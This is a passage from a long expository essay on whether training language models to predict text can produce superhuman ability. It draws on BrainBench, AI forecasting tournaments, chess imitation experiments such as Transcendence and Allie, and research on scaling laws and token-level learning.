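GPT-Neo-125M beat every player but was far below them in general intelligence. A system can therefore predict ordinary text better than people on average without being superhuman in any broader sense, or even close to human level. This refutes the popular version of Mahoney's argument. It also makes the human score a less useful marker of progress in Branwen's account. He estimated that people score about 0.7 bits per character, roughly half the figure from the large version of Shannon's game, so a model can predict better than people long before it reaches the stage where he expected understanding to matter.

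The result seems strange because people write much better than GPT-2. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to give the right probability to all of them. Much of prediction is guessing the sentence structure and which near-synonym the writer chose. These choices hardly matter to a writer or reader, but they affect the loss at nearly every word.

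For the same reason, we can learn little from the contest about what it would take to reduce the model's remaining loss. Suppose that in a passage of 1,000 tokens, a model beats a person by 0.2 bits on each of 990 ordinary tokens, and the person beats the model by five bits on each of the ten tokens that take careful thought. The model wins by 148 bits overall, although the person is better on every difficult token. Reducing the model's loss further might require the person's kind of reasoning, reasoning beyond any person's, or just more knowledge of names and phrases. To find out, researchers would have to compare models with experts who have time to think, on text where most of the prediction takes careful thought.

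## Tests of predicting research findings and future events

Models beat people at guessing ordinary tokens partly because they store more names and phrases. The tokens in the thought experiments about results sections and news stories depend instead on how an experiment or an election turned out. Researchers have also tested models on predicting such outcomes, sometimes before anyone knew them.

### Choosing the real result of an experiment

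*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*) introduced BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with the same background and methods but a different result. They might swap the roles of two brain regions or replace "decreases" with "increases", then adjust any other sentence that would have revealed which version was the original. The new version had to be false but not illogical.

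The human participants read both versions and chose the one they thought was real. For the models, the researchers calculated each model's perplexity on both versions and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice.

BrainBench is therefore an unusually direct test of next-token prediction. The models averaged 81.4 per cent correct, while the 171 human participants, mostly doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and academic staff, averaged 63.4 per cent. When the researchers counted only answers from people in the top fifth of self-rated expertise for the item, the human score rose to 66.2 per cent. Every model beat the human average, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

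In log loss, the models' advantage is about a quarter of a bit per abstract. A predictor that knows only that it is right 81.4 per cent of the time loses 0.69 bits per choice, while one that is right 63.4 per cent of the time loses 0.95. At Shannon's rough figure of one bit per letter, a 250-word abstract contains about 1,400 bits, so even a large lead in predicting results would hardly affect a model's average loss.

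### Memorisation, style and breadth

The abstracts were already public when Luo and colleagues ran the test, so a model might have seen them. The researchers checked for this by comparing each model's perplexity on a passage with how far zlib, a common compression program, could shrink it. If zlib can't compress a passage much but the model predicts it easily, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, while the BrainBench abstracts didn't. But scientific articles that were definitely in some models' training data didn't clearly show it either, so the check could easily miss an abstract that a model had read once. The researchers also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the BrainBench items. That model also beat the experts, which is better evidence that the results didn't depend on memorisation.

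A model could also choose correctly because the altered wording sounds unnatural. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, shows that style can affect a model's choices. Some modern models score below chance on parts of it because the authentic answers are in an old-fashioned style to which the models assign low probability. In BrainBench, however, the two versions differ by only a few words. The models also did much worse when they were given only the sentences with the altered results, and when the researchers swapped in sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so they must have used the rest of the abstract, including the description of the study.

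*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text also excelled at BrainBench, so high scores don't necessarily show that a model reasons from the methods to the result. In theory this isn't surprising, because the chain rule of probability works in any order, and an ideal predictor would give an abstract the same probability in both directions. But a model trained on reversed text processes the conclusion before the experiment. To score well, it must have learned which methods, results and conclusions tend to go together, which is different from inferring what an experiment will show.

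Luo and colleagues suspect that predicting results in neuroscience depends on combining many noisy clues from different subfields, in which case step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help much. They expect combining clues to help less in subjects such as mathematics that rely on deduction. BrainBench is good evidence that a base model can predict findings better than individual experts, probably because it was trained on more papers than they have read. We can't tell how the models would compare with a group of specialists who had a week to study each experiment. Such a group might do well by working with a model, because the correlation in item difficulty was only 0.15 between models and people, compared with 0.75 between one model and another.

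### Questions that nobody could answer yet

Asking about events that haven't happened rules out memorisation completely. The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which people and bots (programs built around language models) assign probabilities to future events. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

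100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for it)

This is the difference between the two teams' log losses, in hundredths of a nat. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which would be less than 0.004 bits if every question had a yes-or-no answer. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), which implies a margin of error of about six points, or 0.09 bits, either way. The tournament could therefore have missed a modest advantage for either side.

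The professionals' lead had been 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, before falling to 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot in the summer. Combining more bots didn't help, since a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to both people and bots. In July 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot only a 15 per cent chance of winning that summer's cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that by 20 August a bot called laertes was first, with 661 points to the leading human's 621. In November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) listed the cup among the contests where AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans. The cup has only about fifty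 questions, so luck has a large effect on the exact order.

A third comparison uses ForecastBench, a continuing test that includes forecasts by superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that it couldn't statistically distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above them for the first time on questions taken from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so they require more judgement than extrapolating a series of statistics. But forecasters can see the market's price and do fairly well by copying it. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to adjust for differences in difficulty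 between their questions and the newer ones.

AI systems haven't reached parity on every type of question. In his November post, Alexander also reports that when the institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. One example of a conditional question is how the chance of a stock market crash changes if a particular party wins an election. Experts told him that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

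### Why forecasting scores don't measure base models

A base model has only the text in its context, while a forecasting system gathers more information. Cassi's program splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds, and gives the results to several models. Another model then examines their reasoning and produces the final probability. ForecastBench's main leaderboard also allows developers to train models further for the task.

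Alexander asked a system from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 per cent and cited 212 sources, at a cost of $8. A second company's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent, depending on how she read the question. Metaculus had earlier estimated that what such systems add to their underlying models is worth about nine months of progress in the models themselves. The models in these comparisons have also been through post-training, which can change how well they predict. In BrainBench, chat versions did worse than their base models.

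Human forecasters also search for information and discuss their reasoning, so this doesn't make the contest unfair. But a good score doesn't show how much of the ability comes from learning to predict text. Making money doesn't always show better judgement either. A founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander thinks speed explains much of this kind of success, because a program can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, while a person may need hours for each one.

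### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could test base models directly by training one only on text written before a certain date and measuring the probabilities it gives to later events. They wouldn't have to wait for the outcomes, and they could draw thousands of questions from history.

Researchers can't get the same result by telling an ordinary model to forget what it knows. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites a finding by Li and others that this instruction leaves a 52 per cent gap between pretended and true ignorance. It also cites a study in which models appeared to predict election winners from biographies but could have remembered who won. Developers' stated cutoff dates don't solve this problem. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), these dates may cover only the first stage of training, while later user feedback or instructions added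 to the finished product can reveal more recent events. The safest cutoff is the model's release date.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) uses a formal version of the requirement, in which the test text must be statistically independent of all training text, including any examples used to teach the model to follow instructions. For a cutoff at the end of 1999, the researchers' filter therefore rejects conversations about subjects that became important only later, even if they already existed. A model could otherwise learn something about the future from the choice of topic alone.

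*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several similar projects. TiMaGPT consists of twelve models the size of GPT-2 small, with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. The ChronoGPT series has one model for each year from 1999 to 2024. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens. TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from before 1913, less than 1/270 of the text used for Llama 3.1.

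It is difficult to keep later material out of a collection of old text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) notes that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still writes "Digitized by Google", a phrase added to old books when they were scanned. Another model, with 13 billion parameters and a 1930 cutoff, correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as the US president in 1936. The researchers treat this answer as a leak from later text, although a well-informed reader in 1930 might have thought Roosevelt a plausible future president.

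For this reason, builders of historical models have concentrated on detecting leaks of later text into the training data rather than on scoring forecasts. Loss on later text would be a poor measure of forecasting because vocabulary and style change. A model trained on text up to 1913 would have a high loss on a newspaper from 1950 even if it had predicted both world wars. A better test would follow BrainBench and compare the probabilities the model assigns to two versions of the same sentence with different outcomes. Until someone runs this test on a large model with no later text in its training data, we won't know how much ability to forecast events comes from learning to predict text alone.

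### How much of the future is chance

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports scores from ForecastBench, whose index gives 100 to someone who is always certain and always right, and 50 to someone who says 50 per cent every time. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and standard language models a little over 61. Harford points out that ordinary people and standard models are much closer to guessing than to perfection.

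But nobody could get close to 100 if the events themselves are uncertain. Harford's examples fit the formula

index = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose that, given all the available information, one outcome of each question has an 89 per cent chance, and a forecaster always says so. Then B is 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.098, and the index is about 69. This forecaster scores the same as the superforecasters, and only clairvoyance could do better. Since we don't know the true chances for real questions, we can't tell how much of the distance between 69 and 100 better forecasting could close.

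Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Alexander quotes, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think human performance is already close to the limit set by chance. The results from 2026 are consistent with this, but also with AI systems passing through the human level as they continue to improve. The bots gained about 19 points on the professionals between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, then only one more point by the summer. The margin of error is six points, so the slowdown is weak evidence either way. Alexander expects a decisive answer within two years.

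People don't predict as well as possible on every task. In BrainBench, experts scored 63 per cent on a task where a score of at least 81 per cent was possible from the text. Forecasts about AI also seem to leave room for improvement. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Chance doesn't explain errors in the same direction year after year, so a better forecaster could have avoided them, although AI forecasters have so far made the same mistake as people.

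## Breadth of expertise and depth of reasoning: experiments on exceeding the demonstrators

The models that beat neuroscientists on BrainBench had probably been trained on far more papers than the neuroscientists had read, which is an advantage in breadth. A perfect predictor of human text would need enough breadth to match every author in their own field. It might also need depth, meaning the ability to reason at greater length or better than any author.

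Predicting text from so many fields requires breadth. A commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* pointed out that a system matching every expert in their own field would be far more capable than any one person, even if it never combined two fields. Language models reached this kind of breadth early. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) report in *Chessformer* that GPT-3.5, a general-purpose model, predicted 53.7 per cent of people's moves in online chess games. Maia-2, a program built to predict human moves, predicted 52.0 per cent, although it had no access to the earlier moves of the game.

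Predicting text requires deep reasoning only where the text records the output of a deeper process, such as Stockfish's play in Nardo's example, a long computation, or years of research. Elsewhere, a predictor with the author's knowledge and reasoning ability would need little else except the ability to infer hidden states.

*An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) distinguishes several grades of superhuman performance. A machine reaches the grade Cunningham calls strong if it makes smaller errors over a whole set of questions than the best single person, and the super-strong grade if it beats whoever is best at each particular question. Breadth is enough for the strong grade, since nobody is best at everything, but the super-strong grade takes more than breadth because the machine must, for example, beat the best beetle expert on beetles.

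### Choosing the most probable answer

A simple calculation shows when a model can exceed its demonstrators, the people or programs whose output it learns to predict. Many people still think this is impossible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, states that an imitator can at best match its demonstrator.

Suppose many people answer a question, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes scatter over many different wrong answers. The calibrated ideal predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.6. If we draw answers at random from its probabilities, 60 per cent will be right, just as for the people, but if we always take the most probable answer, all of them will be right.

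A setting called temperature controls the choice between these two methods. At temperature τ, a program picks answer y with probability

P_τ(y) = P(y)^(1/τ) / Σ_z P(z)^(1/τ)

where the sum covers all possible answers. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictor's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 almost always selects the most probable answer. If the 40 per cent of mistakes consist of four wrong answers with 10 per cent each, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the share of right answers from 60 to 90 per cent. At 0.25 it is 99.7 per cent.

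Suppose that 60 per cent of people give the same wrong answer and 40 per cent give the right one. Sampling at temperature 1 is right 40 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 31 per cent, and always choosing the most probable answer reduces it to 0. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the same result for majority voting, where a program samples many answers and keeps the most common one. As the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote picks the right answer approaches 1 if that answer is more probable than the wrong one, and 0 if it is less probable.

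The most common answer can be right even when most people are wrong, provided their errors are scattered. If 10 per cent of people know the answer and the rest guess evenly among 100 wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only 0.9 per cent. But if 11 per cent shared a misconception, their wrong answer would be more common than the right one.

Lowering the temperature doesn't make the model better at predicting people, and neither did always answering A in Mahoney's version of the Turing test. The ideal predictor's probabilities contain the information needed to outperform the people, but only because the people gave the right answer more often than any other.

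### Chess players below a rating cap

Chess is a good place to test this because ratings measure skill. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91 per cent against them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three transformers, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The models saw only game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without a board or the rules, and had to produce legal moves in the same notation.

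The models then played Stockfish at three of its weaker settings, with 100 games at each. At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of about 1500, above every player in their training data. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicted. At temperature 1, an ideal imitator's expected result in any position is the average of the players' results, which can't be higher than the best player's.

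The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably until they blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the most common move avoids all the blunders.

The model with a cap of 1500 didn't exceed its cap. The researchers think this is because better players' choices are less diverse. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they found less variety in the moves at higher caps. In their words, a 1000-rated player may be like a noisy 1500-rated player, while a 1500-rated player isn't like a noisy 2000-rated one. This is plausible, but three models are little evidence for it. The first two models also reached nearly the same rating from quite different data, so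 about 1500 may have been the limit for a small model that plays without seeing the board.

This is a clear case of denoising, the removal of scattered errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues state that it gives no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert couldn't devise. Any player rated 1500 plays as well as their best models.

An earlier project produced a similar effect. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the first Maia models. Each learned from players in one narrow rating range and played the move it predicted was most likely, without looking ahead. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the model trained on players rated around 1100 reached a Lichess rating of 1487.

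Removing errors from weak players' moves produced a stronger player, but this denoising seems to stop working well below the top level of play. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games, with the players' ratings at the start of each game. They then set its rating to 2500 and had it always choose the most probable move. It didn't match its best demonstrators: it performed at only 2260 against opponents rated about 2500, and lost three quarters of its games against players rated above 2400.

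### Combining what different experts know

*Transcendence* assumes that every expert is equally likely to answer every question. Real experts write mostly about their own subjects, so even a predictor at temperature 1 can beat them.

Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90 per cent of the time and about medicine 50 per cent of the time, and a doctor is right about medicine 90 per cent of the time and about law 50 per cent of the time. On an equal mix of questions, each averages 70 per cent. If the lawyer writes 80 per cent of the text about law and the doctor writes the rest, a calibrated predictor's sampled answers about law are right 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82 per cent of the time. If the doctor also writes 80 per cent of the text about medicine and the lawyer the rest, the predictor averages 82 per cent overall and beats both, though it still does worse than the lawyer on law. If the doctor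 instead wrote 80 per cent of the legal text and the lawyer 80 per cent of the medical text, the predictor would average only 58 per cent.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, give the general condition. Let r be an expert's average score on a question and g the share of the text on that question that the expert writes. For a predictor to beat both experts a and b, it must be true that

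E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

where E means the average over questions. In other words, whoever knows more about a question has to write more about it. Cunningham notes that this may fail for conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where the most talkative people can be the least accurate.

Abreu and colleagues call this effect selection and tested it alongside denoising and a third effect, generalization. They invented a world of fictional people, places and jobs, and gave simulated experts partly false beliefs about it. They then trained language models on short paragraphs written by these experts and had the models complete facts such as someone's birthplace.

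In the denoising test, each expert knew only 20 per cent of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, a model that always chose the most probable answer got more than 80 per cent right. In the selection test, experts knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts but wrote more about what they knew. With enough experts, the models' accuracy was nearly perfect.

The generalization experiment used questions that no expert could answer. Suppose one expert knows that Ana founded a certain company, and another knows that Ana was born in a certain town. Neither can say where the company's founder was born. The researchers trained a model with a billion parameters on separate facts, plus 80,000 combined facts that a single expert could have known. On combinations that no expert knew, the model got 34 per cent right, compared with 20 per cent for a simple shortcut based on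 which names often occur together. Its accuracy rose to more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step, which in the example above is the founder's name.

By Cunningham's definition, a right answer that no expert knows is superhuman in the super-strong sense. But the reasoning takes only two steps, and anyone who read both experts' paragraphs could do it. The model gains by combining expertise, not by reasoning more deeply. This may still be valuable in science, where the two facts could be in papers that nobody has read together. The claim about deeper reasoning needs "skill discovery", where a model would learn to do something that none of its sources could do, and the researchers say their framework doesn't cover this.

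Breadth covers levels of skill as well as subjects. Maia-2 is a single network that predicts the moves of chess players of every strength, given the player's rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where it predicts a blunder for novices and the best move for strong players. Simple formulas applied to the network's activations identified 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to the queen, with about 96 per cent accuracy, which barely changed with the rating. Retraining only the network's final layer to choose the best move raised its accuracy at the lowest rating setting from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent.

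So a network predicting a novice's blunder can contain most of what it needs to find the best move. This supports Yudkowsky's comparison with an actress who makes your mistakes but is less prone to error than you are. But Maia-2 already chose those best moves when predicting strong players, so it drew on the skill of its best demonstrators without exceeding it.

### Learning depth from a chess engine

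A model can learn deeper reasoning than people's by prediction alone only if something in its data did that reasoning. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a chess engine's depth a network can learn from the engine's results in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, allowing 50 milliseconds per move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

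Stockfish gets its estimates by searching through many possible continuations. The transformers trained only on the positions, the moves and the final estimates, and predicted the estimates in one pass through the network. The largest, with 270 million parameters, played whichever move it rated highest and reached a Lichess rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorisation can't explain the puzzle result, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

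The network learned to play much deeper chess than nearly all people can, without seeing any of the search. But the depth came from the demonstrator, Stockfish, and the network didn't capture all of it. Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, while Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2713. The researchers couldn't tell whether larger networks would close the gap.

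The experiment also gave the network more help than web text would. Published Stockfish games show the moves it chose, but usually not its estimate for every alternative. In a comparison of smaller networks, one that learned only Stockfish's preferred moves solved 65.7 per cent of puzzles, while one that learned the estimates solved 83.3 per cent. Most of the difference seems to come from having many more estimates than moves to learn from.

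Programs have also reached new depth of reasoning without a stronger teacher. Leela Chess Zero learns by playing against itself. It uses search to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trains the network on the results. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. Monroe and colleagues report that versions of Leela with search have beaten Stockfish in elite computer tournaments. Leela's depth came from search and the results of games, not from predicting human moves.

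Cunningham imagines how a language model might discover something through prediction that no demonstrator had worked out. Suppose the model trains on astronomical observations that contain a cycle nobody has noticed. It might continue "Where will Venus be on 16 June?" with the answer astronomers would give, but continue "On 16 June, astronomers observed Venus at" with a position based on the real cycle. When he wrote this, Cunningham knew of no clear example of a language model doing it.

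### Finished text leaves out the working

Most human reasoning appears on the web only as a finished product. The essay *Process vs. Product*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues that this makes language models broad but shallow. They train on the Sherlock Holmes stories without a record of how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and on working programs without a record of how anyone debugged them.

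The essay's simplest example is 3523 × 5573 = 19,633,679. Schoolchildren learn long multiplication by practising the steps, but this line shows only the answer. GPT-4 failed to multiply these numbers correctly in ten attempts. A predictor that can't multiply may still get the last digit, which must be 9 because 3 × 3 = 9, and the first one or two by rounding. But its log loss is about 3.3 bits on each digit it has to guess. If the page showed the working first, each digit would follow from a few small steps, and even a fairly weak predictor would lose almost nothing.

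When a text leaves out the author's intermediate steps, perfect prediction becomes more demanding, because the predictor has to reach in one go what the author reached in many steps. The skill also becomes harder to learn, because the text doesn't show how the author reached the result. Both effects matter for a real model, but only the first matters for the calibrated ideal predictor.

Records of people at work would supply some of the missing steps. *Process vs. Product* describes a Google tool trained on the sequence of edits programmers made. Starting with an empty file, it wrote a working skeleton and then added features one at a time, as a programmer might. But if a programmer stopped to think for five minutes, the record showed only a pause. The essay also predicts that a model trained on people's working steps would stay limited to human skill.

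### Hours of writing and a fixed amount of computation

A model has to predict Yudkowsky's rap battle on the fly, and the same is true of other text that took people much longer to write. If an essay of 1,000 tokens took ten hours to write, the author spent an average of 36 seconds on each token, and perhaps several hours on its central idea. A transformer can reuse results from earlier in the text, but it passes every token through the same number of layers.

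This can be read as pressure towards greater ability, because the predictor needs shortcuts. Ruoss and colleagues' network shows that training can produce them, since it evaluates chess positions without the search that Stockfish needs. If networks could learn similar shortcuts for mathematics or medicine, training them to predict experts' conclusions would make them much faster than the experts.

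The same limit can also make predictions fail, because some conclusions have no shortcut, or none that fits in the network. The remaining gap between Ruoss and colleagues' network and Stockfish could be an example of this, although better training might also reduce it.

Human chess games allow a more direct test, because they record how long people thought. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two nearly identical networks to predict moves, but gave only one of them the players' clock readings. The network without the clock played more weakly than people who had plenty of time and more strongly than people who had almost none. In one set of positions where people had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left, they blundered on 11.6 per cent of moves, the network without the clock on 9.5 per cent, and the network with the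 clock on 11.4 per cent. When the researchers set the second network's clock to show plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent.

Both networks did the same amount of computation for every move, so the first one's errors came from missing information about the players' thinking time. Once the input included thinking time, a fixed amount of computation was enough to match the average quality of people's moves. But these were fast online games, in which people with plenty of time still took only about 4.5 seconds per move.

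Allie's games show the limit on computation more clearly. Without search, sampling at temperature 1, it played at a rating of 2136 against players rated 2500. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues then let it look ahead, using its own predictions of people's moves and of who would win, all learned from human games. An average of 50 simulated continuations per move raised its performance to 2318. When they kept that average but used more simulations where Allie predicted a person would think longer, its performance rose to 2528, about the same as its opponents'.

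The search deepened Allie's reasoning, though only up to the level of the strongest demonstrators, and it did so through computation outside the network. It also made Allie better at predicting the moves of players rated 2300 and above. Strong players' moves depend on calculation that the network couldn't do in one pass, so it needed extra computation to predict them well. Developers can similarly give language models extra computation by training them to reason before they predict.

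## Measurements of what lower loss buys in capability

Answers to long sums and chess moves that take deep calculation make up such a small part of all text that learning to predict them hardly changes a model's average loss.

### One token in ten thousand

Suppose that one token in 10,000 takes real reasoning to predict, and that a model learns this reasoning. The probability it gives to the right token in these places rises from 0.1 to 0.9, which reduces its loss there by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 nats. Averaged over all tokens, the improvement is

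2.2 / 10,000 = 0.00022 nats per token

Suppose the model instead learns something about style, such as which of two synonyms writers prefer, and this lowers its loss by 0.01 nats on every token. The average loss falls about 45 times as much, but hardly anyone reading the model's output would notice a difference.

Small improvements late in training can therefore matter a great deal. Once a model has learned nearly everything about style, a further fall of 0.01 nats has to come from something other than style. It could come from learning 45 separate reasoning skills, each needed to predict a different one in every 10,000 tokens. This example puts numbers on Branwen's argument about the last fractions of a bit.

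The same calculation also suggests that models may learn style long before reasoning, and that a network may never learn to reason if it is too small or its training stops too early.

Rare tokens can still have a strong effect on training. After each prediction, training pushes up the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A reasoning token with p = 0.1 gets a push of 0.9, while a comma with p = 0.95 gets only 0.05. But a stranger's surname also gets a strong push, and surnames are far more common than difficult derivations. Those pushes do little to help the model predict the next surname, and they make the signal from the rare reasoning tokens harder to pick up.

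### Skills in order of usefulness

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, developed a theory of the order in which models learn. They suppose that prediction depends on a long list of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some help with many tokens and others with very few, and the model learns the most useful ones first. The theory also assumes that the k-th quantum helps with a share of tokens

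p_k ∝ 1 / k^(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each token depends on one quantum, and its loss is b before the model learns that quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + c/n^α

where c is another constant. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, and the loss falls as a power of the size, as in the Chinchilla formula. If a model instead needs a certain number of examples of each quantum, n grows more slowly than the amount of data, and the exponent for data is α/(α + 1).

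Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size in the Pythia family of language models. If the theory is right, halving the loss that remains above a would take 2^(1/0.083), or about 4,200, times as many quanta as the model already has. Nearly all the skills would therefore lie in the late part of the curve, and each would lower the loss very little. The 475th quantum on the list would help with about one token in 10,000. The millionth would help with about one in 40 million, which is still some 375,000 examples in Llama 3.1's training text.

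The researchers first tested the theory on artificial data with 500 tasks. In each task, a network had to compute whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones, and the tasks' frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task suddenly, and mostly learned the more common tasks first, while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several quanta, though they concede that learning may simply be gradual. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by how training on each one would change the smallest model's parameters. Some groups corresponded to recognisable skills,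 such as continuing a numbered list. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. The theory predicted 1.08, and the method's uncertainty was at least 0.2.

Later work has found problems with the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that it predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the theory treats skills as independent. If difficult skills build on easier ones, their frequency alone doesn't determine when a model learns them. For example, someone who knows algebra needs far fewer examples to learn calculus than someone who doesn't. A smooth power law also doesn't prove that there are separate skills. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the exponent without a list of skills. It uses how quickly longer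 context reduces uncertainty about the next token and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance. Its predictions closely matched the learning curves of small models on two collections of text.

The theory is still useful for thinking about skills beyond human ability. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast when a model will learn a skill by estimating how often the skill would help it predict its training text. For superhuman reasoning, this means estimating how often a text contains a conclusion that no person could have reached from what came before. More passes over the same text wouldn't help, because, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) notes, repetition creates no new rare skills. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses the theory to argue that a network able to express more kinds of computation can learn more skills with the same number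 of parameters and tokens.

### Sudden steps under a smooth average

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the losses of individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. A typical token's loss stayed high, then fell over a fairly short period and levelled off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the middle of the fall the token's learning time. They could use the distribution of learning times to reconstruct how fast the average loss fell, whether they varied the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model.

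The order in which the model learned tokens supports the idea that style comes first. On average, it learned tokens in books, papers and general web pages first, then those in maths and factual material, and finally those in explicit reasoning, question answering and code. Rare tokens came later than common ones, as did tokens that depended on a long stretch of earlier text. The typical fall in loss for reasoning tokens was only about 1 per cent smaller than the figure for all tokens, so a smaller gain per token doesn't explain why the model learned them late.

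Wang and colleagues trained a small network on artificial arithmetic expressions with difficulty levels from one to ten, all equally common. The network learned the levels in order, and its average loss fell roughly in a straight line instead of following a power law. So the shape of the average loss curve depends on how many easy and difficult things there are to learn.

The fitted curves are a simplification because they allow each token only one main fall in loss, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at several model sizes. Some tokens were still unlearned at the end, and we can't tell from their flat curves whether they are noise or whether their loss would have started to fall in a longer run. A network can also make progress while its loss stays flat. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes networks that gradually built up useful internal features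 while still performing poorly, then suddenly mastered the whole task. This makes it somewhat more plausible that training can get through a stretch where partial skill barely lowers the loss, though algorithmic exercises are much simpler than a research problem.

### Benchmark scores and compression

In practice, average loss is quite a good guide to a model's abilities, even though it tells us so little about difficult tokens. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 base models from many developers, with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how well each model compressed recent web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, using about 100 million characters of each. For a language model, this is the same as measuring log loss. They compared the results with scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics.

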